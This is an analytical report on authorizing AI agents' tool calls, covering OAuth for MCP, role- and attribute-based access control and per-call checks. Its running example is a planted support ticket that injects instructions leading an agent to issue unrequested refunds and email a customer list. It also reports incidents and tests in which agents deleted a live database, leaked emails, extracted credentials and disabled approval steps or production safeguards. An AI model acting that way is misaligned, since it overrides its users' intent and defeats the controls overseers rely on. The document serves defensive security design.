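The latest MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. Servers that communicate over HTTP and support authorization should follow its OAuth rules. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages through standard input and output should take their credentials from their environment, such as a key in a configuration setting.

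When a server follows the OAuth rules, the client (the part of the host program that connects to the server) must specify that server when it requests a token and must send the token with every HTTP request. The server must verify that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the client's token on to another service. If the company put an MCP server in front of its payments service, the MCP server would need a separate token for the payments service, which it could obtain through token exchange.

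Some of the July revision's smaller changes make exchanges between clients and authorization servers more secure. An agent may use many tool servers, each with its own authorization server, and an attacker who controls one authorization server could trick the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) therefore requires clients to check the issuer of an authorization response whenever the response identifies one. Clients must also not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. Tabata concludes that the changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts and that companies can apply their existing OAuth practice.

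The specification also has a rule against confused deputies, but it covers a narrower case than Hardy's compiler. Some MCP servers act as proxies and use a single fixed identity with an outside service. An attacker with a stolen authorization code could get a token through such a proxy without the user's consent. The proxy must therefore obtain the user's consent for each dynamically registered client. Dana has already consented to her support application, so the rule does not stop the application from requesting a harmful refund after reading a ticket.

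The Model Context Protocol specification does not cover how the authorization server works. Whoever builds the tool server chooses its scopes and decides whether to apply any rules to a call's arguments. A payments server could therefore meet every requirement in the specification and still accept calls 1, 2 and 3 with a single token for `refunds.create`.

### Should a company register its agents?

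In a draft, Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity. They argue that because companies already have standards for identifying workloads, inventing separate ones for agents would duplicate work and produce incompatible systems. Each agent would get exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential cryptographically linked to it. The system that issues the credential could first check the agent's software and the machine it runs on, and would renew the credential automatically. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys because such keys do not convey an identity and are hard to replace.

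The draft also prohibits giving the model access to any credentials, since injected text could cause it to reveal them. At the support desk, the application would instead attach the token after the model outputs a call. The planted ticket could then not extract the token from the model, but the application would still attach it to calls 2, 3 and 4.

The July 6, 2026 version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft was still an individual proposal. By September 9, the IETF working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group draft. This indicates support for the approach, but a working-group draft is not yet a standard.

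Help Net Security's article argues against treating agents like employees. An employee stays for years, whereas an agent may start other agents that exist for a few seconds. A company that creates a directory entry for each of them will have more entries to clean up and will end up reviewing the access of agents that no longer exist. The article instead proposes issuing a token for one specific action, without a directory entry, and ending the permission when the task ends.

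This is a good objection to registering every running copy of an agent, but a weaker one against the IETF draft, which also relies on short-lived credentials that software issues automatically. Both proposals use OAuth and token exchange. The company could register the support agent once, with a named owner, and issue temporary credentials to each copy. Without a register, an investigator who found "support-agent" in a token might not know who was responsible for it.

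Companies seem to lose track of their agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Strata, only 21% maintained a real-time register of agents, and another 32% had records that were not updated in real time. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments* describes another Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity company Token Security, which received 418 responses in January 2026. When an agent exceeded its permitted scope, according to the Alliance, 38% of respondents required human approval, 24% required a log entry, and only 11% blocked the action automatically.

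Even a complete register would not determine which refund Dana wanted. The IETF draft uses the term "mission" for the task a user gives an agent, usually in ordinary language. Under the draft, someone or something translates the mission into a list of required permissions before the agent requests a token, but the translation method and the policy format are out of scope. For Dana's request, the translation would have to extract $40 and order 1182 from her message and exclude order 2207 and the customer list.

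## Role-based access control between services

When a refund request arrives with the support agent's credential, the payments service has to decide what the agent may do. Companies often use roles to make this decision. Role-based access control was built for staff in places like hospitals and banks, and some of its assumptions do not hold for agents.

### Roles for people in organizations

Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed the model in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) as an alternative to letting users decide who else can access files. They argued that in many organizations the files belong to the company or agency, not the employees who use them, so access should depend on a person's job. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that right on to a nurse. An administrator gives employees a role when they join, changes it when they change jobs and removes it when they leave.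 The permissions attached to each role change slowly, so this approach saves a lot of work where staff turnover is high.

In the 1992 model, a role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a program together with the data it uses. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank where tellers record deposits and an accounting supervisor makes corrections. Both need to read and write the same fields in the same files, so permission to read and write those files would not separate the two jobs. The jobs differ in which program runs and what it writes to the log. Developers decide what data a transaction touches when they design it, and from then on the system only has to check three rules:

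1. A person needs an active role to execute any transaction.
2. The active role must be one that the person is authorized to hold.
3. The active role must include the transaction.

Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee that the transaction will run. For instance, a trainee might hold the Supervisor role with extra restrictions. RBAC has allowed further checks like these since it was first published.

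### The formal model

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) developed this idea into a family of models. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) then combined the earlier work. According to NIST, the proposal became a US industry standard in 2004.

The core of the 2001 version has a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. A permission pairs an operation with an object, such as reading with a prescription file. Two relations connect the sets:

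- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment, contains a pair (u, r) for every role r that user u holds.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment, contains a pair (p, r) for every permission p that belongs to role r.

A user can hold many roles, and a role can have many users. The same is true of permissions and roles. When a user starts a session s, the user activates some or all of the roles that UA gives them. Access then depends on a single condition:

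> Session s may use permission p if and only if (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r that is active in s.

At the support desk, UA contains (Dana, support), and PA pairs the support role with creating refunds and sending email. The condition includes no amount. To limit each of Dana's refunds to $500, the company can define "create a refund of up to $500" as a separate operation, much like a transaction in the 1992 model, or have the payments service check the limit separately. Both methods allow all three refunds because each is under $500. They also allow the email with the customer list because the role includes sending email.

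The model also covers separation of duty, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone. A static rule prohibits anyone from holding two conflicting roles, while a dynamic rule lets someone hold both but not activate them together. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must drop the cashier role, and therefore close the cash drawer, before approving corrections to it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a more flexible dynamic rule, under which the same person may both initiate and authorize payments but may not authorize a payment they initiated. To enforce this rule, the system needs the user's identity as well as their role.

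A shared agent can defeat a rule that requires two people to complete a task. Suppose Dana may prepare refunds above $500 but her supervisor has to approve them, and both work through the support agent. If the agent presents only its own service credential, the payments service receives the preparation and the approval from the same user. The service cannot verify that two people were involved unless the requests also identify Dana and her supervisor, as tokens from a token exchange would.

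### How roles came to govern programs

Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being. They mention that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", but leave these out for simplicity. The formal extension is easy because U can contain programs as well as people, but in practice a program first needs a way to prove its identity.

Services often authenticate each other with mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and each side proves that it has the private key for its certificate. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, specifies what goes into the certificate. The support agent's certificate might contain the name `spiffe://example.com/support-agent` and would expire within hours or days, so a stolen key would soon be useless.

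A policy then connects the name to a role. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has RBAC built in. Suppose the company's payroll program has to read a stored set of tax tables. An administrator could define this role for it (the version line is left out):

```yaml
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: tax-table-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["configmaps"]
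  resourceNames: ["tax-tables"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

A second object, a role binding, gives the role to the payroll program's service account. The role and the binding correspond closely to PA and UA. But Kubernetes has no equivalent of activating a role for a session, so every role bound to an account applies to every request. The permissions add up because a role cannot contain deny rules.

Kubernetes checks whether a caller may perform a type of operation separately from whether a particular request is acceptable. The role check uses the caller's identity, the verb, the type of object and, if the request includes one, the object's name. It does not examine the contents of a new object. A later stage called admission control does, and it can refuse an object that the caller's role allows it to create. For example, a role might let a program start containers, while an admission rule refuses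 any container configured to have full control of the machine.

Kubernetes roles control requests to Kubernetes itself. For requests between the company's own services, administrators can use a service mesh, a layer of proxies that carries the traffic and verifies the certificates. A typical rule would let `support-agent` send POST requests to the `/refunds` address of the payments service. Calls 1, 2 and 3 are all POST requests to that address.

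### When a model chooses the calls

Roles suit the payroll program well. Its calls are fixed in its code, so an administrator can read the code or a month of logs, list the operations and build a role that allows only those. The role stays correct unless a developer changes the program. Surapani and colleagues contrast such programs with agents, which choose their tools as they run and let untrusted text affect later choices.

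For an agent, the role has to contain every permission that any of its tasks might require. So far only refunds and email have mattered at the support desk, but the agent also has to read records. A fuller account of its work might include four kinds of task:

| Task | Permissions required |
|---|---|
| Summarize tickets | Read tickets |
| Refund a charge | Read orders, create refunds |
| Answer a customer | Read tickets, read customer records, send email |
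| Correct an address | Read customer records, update customer records |

Together, the tasks require six permissions. Dana's request for a summary and a refund requires only three: reading tickets, reading orders and creating refunds. The agent still has all six while it works on her request, including the two that call 4 needs, reading customer records and sending email.

Sessions would partly solve this problem. The company could create one role per task and have the support application activate only the roles for summaries and refunds when Dana's message arrives. Four roles would be enough for any mixture of tasks, because a session can have several roles active at once. The mail service would refuse call 4, as long as the application chose the roles before the model read any tickets. Calls 2 and 3 would still go through, because they use the same permission as the refund Dana asked for.

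The set of tasks can also grow without anyone reviewing the role. Surapani and colleagues point out that if an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments, it can do more without any change to its code. They recommend requiring a new approval whenever a tool is added or its schema changes. For a conventional program, a new release is a natural time for such a review.

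### Why conditions multiply roles

A company might respond by making roles more specific, but the number of roles can grow quickly. Suppose what the agent may do for a customer depends on whether the order is recent and whether the customer has verified their identity. Anyone may ask about an order's status. Store credit requires a recent order, an address change requires a verified customer, and a refund requires both.

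This takes four roles, one for each combination of answers. Activating a "recent order" role and a "verified customer" role together can't restrict refunds to cases where both conditions hold, because permissions from different roles only add up. If either role included refunds, it would allow them when only one condition holds. Refunds therefore need a separate role for the case where both hold.

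With k independent yes/no conditions there are 2^k combinations, and if each combination needs different permissions, the company needs 2^k roles. Three conditions can require eight roles and ten can require 1,024. The company needs fewer roles when combinations share permissions. If it allows refunds only when all ten conditions hold, it needs one role for refunds and one for everything else. Still, *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, 2010) reports that large organizations trying to account for changing conditions such as the time of day can end up with thousands of roles, a problem known as role explosion.

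An agent makes this worse because the conditions depend on the order and the customer, which change with each call. Even if the company created all the roles, the application would have to look up the facts and switch roles before every refund. The application would then be making most of the decision, and the role would only record the result.

### Rules about attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) tests the facts directly. A rule weighs attributes of the requester, the action, the object and the circumstances. Kuhn gives the example of a bank that admits tellers between 7:30 am and 5:00 pm, and admits supervisors and auditors during the same hours if they also have management authorization. For refunds, the company could write:

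```text
allow refund if
    requester.role = "support"
    and amount <= requester.refund_limit
    and amount = order.duplicate_charge
```

The role and limit come from the directory, the amount and order number from the call, and the duplicate charge from the billing records. The rule allows the $40 refund on order 1182. It blocks the $400 refund on order 2207 unless the billing records show a duplicate charge of $400 on that order. If order 2207 has a duplicate charge of $90, the rule allows call 3, even though Dana never mentioned the order. Blocking that call would require another attribute, the list of orders Dana's request covers, which no billing system holds.

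Relationship-based access control bases access decisions on how people and objects are connected, such as who owns a file or belongs to a team. At the support desk, a rule might allow a refund only if the order belongs to a customer who opened a ticket assigned to Dana. The service would need records of who placed each order, who opened each ticket and who is handling it. If the planted ticket asks for a refund on a stranger's order, the rule blocks both the $400 and the $90 refund. But if the sender placed order 2207 himself and his ticket is in Dana's queue, both refunds pass, because the rule doesn't check whether the company owes him money.

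A similar rule for email could require the recipient to be the customer whose ticket Dana is handling. It would block call 4 because the address belongs to no customer. But unless the rule also covered the email's contents, the agent could still reply to the planted ticket and send the customer list to whoever submitted it.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) may require up to 2^n rules for n attributes, so it does not remove the worst case that Kuhn describes. It also makes permissions harder to review. Instead of looking up what a person's roles allow, an auditor may have to run a large set of rules in the order the system applies them. Kuhn warns that this can make it impossible to determine how much risk a given position carries.

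He proposes combining the two. In a system with ten yes/no attributes, four of them stable and six changeable, the stable ones could determine up to 16 roles and the changeable ones up to 64 rules, in place of up to 1,024 of either. He describes three ways to connect roles and attributes:

- Attributes such as the time of day determine which role a user has at the moment.
- The role becomes one attribute among many, as in the refund rule above. This is flexible, but the company gradually loses the easy review that roles provide.
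- The role sets the maximum, and rules about attributes can only reduce it. If the active roles grant the set of permissions P and the rules allow the set R, the user gets P ∩ R.

Using the role as an upper limit on permissions seems to suit an agent best. An auditor could see from the service role alone that the support agent can only refund charges, send email and handle a few kinds of record, while the rules for each refund could be as narrow as the company's data allows. This also agrees with the 1992 model, in which having the right role was necessary but not sufficient. Kuhn co-wrote that model and naturally favours keeping it, but his argument about review is valid regardless.

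### The Capital One breach

An outsider who gains access to a service role can do a great deal of damage. In 2019, the bank Capital One lost the personal information of roughly 106 million people, according to Seattle Met (2023). The bank rented servers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the attacker got in through a misconfigured firewall.

Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, sets out the steps. Martini, an FBI agent, swore the complaint against Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee. The misconfiguration let commands from outside reach one of Capital One's servers and run there. A file that Thompson had posted online contained three commands:

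1. The first obtained security credentials for an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role".
2. The second used that account to list the bank's storage folders. The file named more than 700 of them.
3. The third used the same account to copy data from the folders that the role had permission to read.

The copied data came mainly from credit card applications and included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in its *Superseding Indictment* (2021) that Thompson had used the same approach to take data from more than 30 organizations. In June 2022, a jury convicted her of wire fraud and several computer offences.

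The server acted as a confused deputy when it ran an outsider's command and handed over its credentials. The U.S. Attorney's Office described each subsequent copying command as an implicit claim to come from a user with permission to send it. The storage service accepted the commands because the credentials were genuine and the role had the permission. In the formal model, (p, r) was in PA and r was active.

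Capital One's logs contained signs that the role was too broad. Martini reports that the firewall's role did not normally list folders. The role also opened one of the stolen files only once between January 1 and July 20, 2019, on the day the files were copied. An administrator who compared what the role could do with what it normally did could have found permissions to remove, and an alert on the first listing command might have exposed the intrusion in March. The bank learned of the leak from a stranger's email on July 17.

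Both measures depend on the program having a normal pattern of use. The support agent's logs would be a much weaker guide, because Dana's next request may require a permission the agent has not used for three months, and an unusual call may just reflect an unusual request. The planted ticket attack is also easier in one respect, because the sender only has to get the agent to make calls with credentials it already has, whereas Thompson had to obtain the credentials and send the commands herself.

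### What cloud role policies restrict for agents

An agent that runs in a public cloud normally works under the same kind of role as any other program there. In AWS, the permissions of a role come from policies that list actions, the resources they apply to and, optionally, conditions. If the company kept its refund code in Lambda, an AWS service that runs a function on request, the support agent's policy might contain:

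```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111122223333:function:refund"
}
```

This lets the agent run the refund function and no other. Conditions could also restrict the call to certain hours or to the company's network. But the order number and amount are in the function's input, and AWS offers no condition on that input, so the policy treats calls 1, 2 and 3 alike. A check on the amount has to go into the function's code or into a separate component in front of it. AWS sells such a component for agents, but it decides on each tool call and is not part of the role's policy.

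Role policies can be more precise for services that the cloud provider runs itself, because the provider can interpret the requests. In Amazon's DynamoDB database, a condition can limit a program to rows with particular keys. In Amazon's email service, a condition can limit the recipients, but the role could not permanently include the address of the customer Dana is helping, because the customer changes with every ticket.

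AWS session policies could help with this. A program can supply one when it takes on a role, and for that session it gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, which is Kuhn's P ∩ R. The support application could start a new session for each of Dana's requests, with a session policy that leaves out email when she has asked only for a summary and a refund. The application would have to write that policy from her message, and the narrowest policy it could write for the refund function would still allow a refund of any amount on any order.

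Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure similarly assign a role to a program's identity and limit the role to part of the company's resources. Their policies also work best for the provider's own services and named resources. If the company runs its payments service as an ordinary application on one of these clouds, the provider's role policy can control whether the support agent may reach it, but the service itself has to interpret the refund request.

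## Why a valid credential does not settle whether a tool call is allowed

The payments service can establish that the support agent's credential is genuine and that its role includes refunds. Calls 2 and 3 pass both checks, although Dana asked for neither refund. Several researchers conclude from gaps like this that a further component has to decide on each tool call. Their argument has four premises:

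1. An agent's credential usually permits more than the current task needs.
2. The agent may propose a call that the task does not require, because of planted text, an error or excess initiative.
3. The firewall, the login and the role check normally lack the facts that would reveal this, namely what the task is and where the call's arguments came from.
4. A prompt telling the model to behave is not a dependable check, because the same model reads the planted text.

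Therefore, a component outside the model should decide on each call, using those facts.

The first two premises cover how a harmful call can arise, and the other two cover why the existing controls and the model itself may not stop it. The conclusion is a recommendation, so it also depends on how much damage a wrong call could do; an agent that can only look up the weather has little need for the extra check.

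### Credentials cover more than one task

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a company that lets its agent read, export, create and delete records because different workflows need different permissions. A user asks to see this period's records with a summary of any anomalies. The request requires only read access, but the agent's credential would also let it export every record or delete some.

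The support desk has a similar gap, since the agent has six permissions and Dana's request needs three. The gap can be much wider on a personal computer. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging channels, long-term memory and tools. OpenClaw agents can directly use the host's files, command line, web browser and application services, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) adds that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can by default also use all the credentials stored there.

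None of these sources measures how often a credential grants more access than the task needs. But such excess is to be expected, because administrators usually grant access before anyone knows what the user will ask for.

Companies could respond by issuing narrower tokens, and often should. An agent with read-only access to a calendar cannot delete a meeting, whatever text it has read. With Rich Authorization Requests, a token can even specify one order and one amount. Unlike a check on the agent's own calls, a narrow token also limits what a thief can do with it.

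However, someone has to decide how narrow the token should be, and the answer may change during the task. Zhu and Wang consider a user who asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. That record is unknown when the task starts, so a token that permitted deletion from the outset would cover every record the agent found. Zhu and Wang therefore grant permission to read first, and permission to delete one particular record only after the user has chosen it. This amounts to per-call authorization, because the system decides on a single deletion just before it happens, with knowledge of the request.

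### How often planted text still works

Premise 2 would matter less if planted text no longer worked, and developers have made a lot of progress toward that. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection, where instructions are hidden in third-party content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI measured this with the kind of automated attacker it also uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

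Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published a broader comparison in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of its results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two results for Opus 5, one from Anthropic's system card and one from another Gray Swan test.

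| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attempts | 2.5% | iAfrica |
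| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The choice of model matters a lot. Nvidia's Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and open-weight models generally did worse in the tracker. Gray Swan says it controls the findings, although it developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's last place gives some reason to believe this.

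The rows are not directly comparable, because a rate per query is naturally lower than the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 19% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, but someone who can submit one support ticket can usually submit many. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the zero successes against Opus 5 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

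Results also vary with the setting. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported no successful injections in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Opus 5 is much more resistant, but a company still should not apply a rate from one setting to another. Finding a rate for the right setting can be hard. In a comparison of developers' documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found injection results for four settings from Anthropic, a single score for one setting from OpenAI and none from Google.

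Longer office tasks may give attackers more opportunities. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor also claims that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

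Planted text rarely works on the best models, but it works often enough to matter for an agent that reads thousands of tickets from strangers and can move money. It works most of the time on some other models.

### Calls with no attacker behind them

An agent can also exceed its task without any planted text. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted his live database despite his instructions to freeze all changes. The agent had working access to the database, so no login or role check blocked the deletion.

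OpenAI tested for this kind of excess initiative by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor, Astra, did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The incident is a poor example of misused valid access because the agents were never supposed to have access to Hugging Face's systems.

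The perfect score does not mean that Astra always stays within its task. OpenAI's system card describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's article about the card, lists some of the flagged behavior:

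- extracting a service's credential and using it to read workplace messages;
- changing a deployment script to get around a production safeguard;
- creating users directly in a database instead of going through the application's access controls;
- scheduling an automation after enabling every available action and turning off approval for individual actions.

Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it had fewer flags in total. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra sometimes tried to attack outside software maintainers during simulated security challenges, although other models simulated every tool call and no real systems were involved. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

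The last item on Socket's list is why a company has to prevent an agent from changing or disabling the controls on its own calls. If an agent can turn off the approval step, that step restrains it only as long as the agent leaves it on.

### *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues describe in detail how agents misused access their owners had granted. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner but could also receive messages from other people. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

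In one case, a woman who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own mail setup instead, after she had approved that step twice. It lost access to its email until the owner reinstalled the software, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

In another case, a non-owner claimed to be short of time and asked the same agent for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine messages. A second agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but revealed it when the same person asked for the whole email.

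The agents also refused some requests. One would not forge a sender's address, however the researcher framed the exercise, and another would not edit stored emails. When a researcher asked two agents separately to move a file, one refused and the other complied. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures occur in early systems and did not try to estimate how often, so the cases don't give failure rates.

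The agents' credentials for the mailboxes were valid, so the mail service had no grounds to refuse their requests for emails. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that every attack involving unauthorized use of tools succeeded because nothing stood between the model's decision and the tool. This plausibly explains the successful attacks but neglects the attempts that failed because the model refused. The paper also describes the agents as publicly deployed, although they ran in a laboratory.

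The study supports a check outside the model more strongly than it supports the full four-premise argument. The people who obtained the emails did not own the mailbox, so a rule that allowed only the owner to access it would have stopped them without using any information about the task. The researchers had placed no such restrictions on the tools. The rule would still have to run where the requester's identity is known, because the mail service receives only the agent's credential.

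It would also have to cover the right actions. Chen and colleagues suggest giving non-owners read-only tools, but listing emails is a read operation, so this restriction alone would not have prevented the disclosure of the 124 records.

### The facts that the other controls lack

At the support desk, Dana is entitled to refund either order, so the requester's identity is not enough to decide whether call 3 should be allowed. The call is wrong because her message does not mention order 2207 and the order number came from a customer's ticket. The refund request does not show what her message said or where the order number came from.

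Surapani and colleagues represent the missing information with two graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them. A provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow, such as from a ticket into the arguments of a refund. For call 3, the delegation graph shows an unbroken chain from Dana to her agent to the payments service, but only the provenance graph shows the route from the ticket. They argue that a system should evaluate both graphs together when the agent makes a call.

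Whether an argument's source is acceptable depends on the task. If Dana had asked for refunds on all of today's duplicate charges, the order numbers would rightly come from the tickets and billing records. A rule that rejected every argument from a ticket would block those refunds.

Systems can also lose information they once had. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenClaw's gateway, which connects the agent to its messaging channels, may establish exactly who is sending a message. But it checks only whether the sender is the owner when deciding which tools to make available, so a stranger and a trusted colleague get the same tools.

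Premise 3 includes the word "normally" because developers can pass the missing facts to existing controls. ceLLMate does this with its browser policies, and a detailed token does it for a single refund. In both cases, a component must first turn the user's request into a limit that a program can check.

### Leaving enforcement to the receiving service

Many developers would put these checks in the payments service, with good reason. The service has the billing records, so it can verify that order 1182 has a duplicate charge that nobody has refunded yet. It also receives every refund request, including any that bypass the support application. A company that relied only on a check inside the agent's host program would miss those requests.

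TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's authorization. This check would hold each user to their own refund limit, but it would not stop call 3, because Dana is allowed to refund $90 herself. The billing records might even show that the customer is owed the money, but the agent would still have acted on a stranger's instruction without Dana's knowledge.

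The support application could send the payments service a trustworthy record of what Dana requested. The service would then decide whether to allow each call, outside the model and with knowledge of the task, which is consistent with the argument's recommendation. The only disagreement would be about which component should make the decision.

This arrangement is not possible with some tools. A company that uses an outside email provider may be unable to add its own rules to the provider's software. When an agent deletes a folder with a shell command, the operating system checks the account's permissions, and no separate service receives the request.

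### Is this just attribute-based access control?

An ordinary attribute-based rule can allow a refund only if the order is among those the user requested. Zhu and Wang accept that attribute-based access control and several other established models "can enforce a request bound once it is represented." In their comparison, roles and OAuth scopes do not adapt to the individual request, but attribute-based access control does if somebody writes a policy for it.

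Per-call authorization therefore uses the same access model as attribute-based access control. A company that already has a system for attribute-based rules should probably extend it to agents instead of buying a separate one.

Chen and colleagues propose checking tool calls in a router between agents and models, and they regard this location as the new part of their proposal. The router would identify the caller from a token and see the tool call in the model's output before the tool ran. The support application has the same three advantages, although they claim that no other component does. It has logged Dana in, receives the model's output, and runs the tool. The payments service also has them if it receives a token that identifies Dana. Chen and colleagues work on the router they recommend, which may explain the strong claim.

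Their access model is plain RBAC, modeled on Kubernetes. Dana's role includes refunds, so the router would allow calls 1, 2 and 3. Moving the check to a better location does not help if the rule is still based only on roles and tools.

The inputs seem to be the more important novelty. In a conventional system, attributes come from directories and databases that administrators maintain. Here, the deciding attribute has to come from a sentence Dana typed a minute ago, and the system must keep planted text from changing it. Zhu and Wang derive a short-lived record of what the request permits. This record can only reduce what the existing policy allows, so a mistake in it cannot give the agent new permissions. It can still be too broad for the request, and they identify its precision as the main remaining bottleneck in their system. The support application is a convenient place for the check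 largely because it has Dana's message and tracks which text came from the tickets.

### A flaw in Azure's MCP server

Uchibeke presents per-call authorization as the answer to a wide range of security failures, including CVE-2026-26118, a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. He describes the flaw as server-side request forgery that an attacker exploited with a valid credential, and argues that "no policy governed execution."

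In server-side request forgery, a caller gets a server to send a request to an address the caller chooses. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the caller cannot, or it may attach its own credentials to the request. The server is then a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, which gives some reason to describe the problem as one of authority.

By Uchibeke's own description, it is still an ordinary server bug. Developers usually fix such flaws by making the server check addresses and send its credentials only to approved ones. The server would need this fix whether the caller was an agent, a conventional program or a person. The valid credential does not make the case unusual either, since many software flaws are exploitable only after logging in.

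Per-call authorization might have provided a second defence. If the harmful address appeared in the arguments of a tool call, a rule listing the approved addresses could have blocked the call. But an attacker with a valid credential may be able to call the server directly, bypassing any check in the agent's host program.

Unlike the support desk case, the Azure attack depends on a defect, so the harmful request fails once the developers repair the server. The payments service has no such defect. It correctly processes a refund that the agent is allowed to make, and call 3 is wrong only because of what Dana asked for. CVE-2026-26118 is weak evidence for premise 3 because a server can detect a forbidden address without information about anyone's task.

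### Why the model cannot be the only check

Dana's employer could add a line to the system message telling the model to issue only the refunds she requests and to ignore instructions in tickets. This would be easy and would probably help, but the model processes that line and the planted ticket as parts of the same text. Shapira and colleagues argue that this makes prompt injection a structural feature of such systems rather than a bug that developers can fix. They also note that OpenClaw's instructions identify the model's owner but give the model no way to verify who is writing.

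A structural weakness can still be rare in practice, as Astra's 0.21% shows. Premise 4 is only that the prompt is not dependable. An engineer can read a rule that limits refunds to order 1182 and work out which calls it allows, but nobody can read the line in the system message and work out which tickets will defeat it.

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Many people nonetheless expect better models to solve it, and they have a strong case based on the trend. Astra's failure rate is about one-eighteenth of the 3.77% that OpenAI gives for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests no longer showed much difference between them.

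Training can also teach a model to do something like the per-call check itself. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system that retrains an agent to consider before each action whether it serves the user's request. After retraining, off-the-shelf attacks on two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. One of the models also completed slightly more ordinary tasks, 64.95% compared with 61.86% before retraining.

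Attackers did better when they could rewrite an injection around 250 times, succeeding in up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as known weak spots. That is at most four tasks, so the percentage is imprecise, but the retrained model was not immune.

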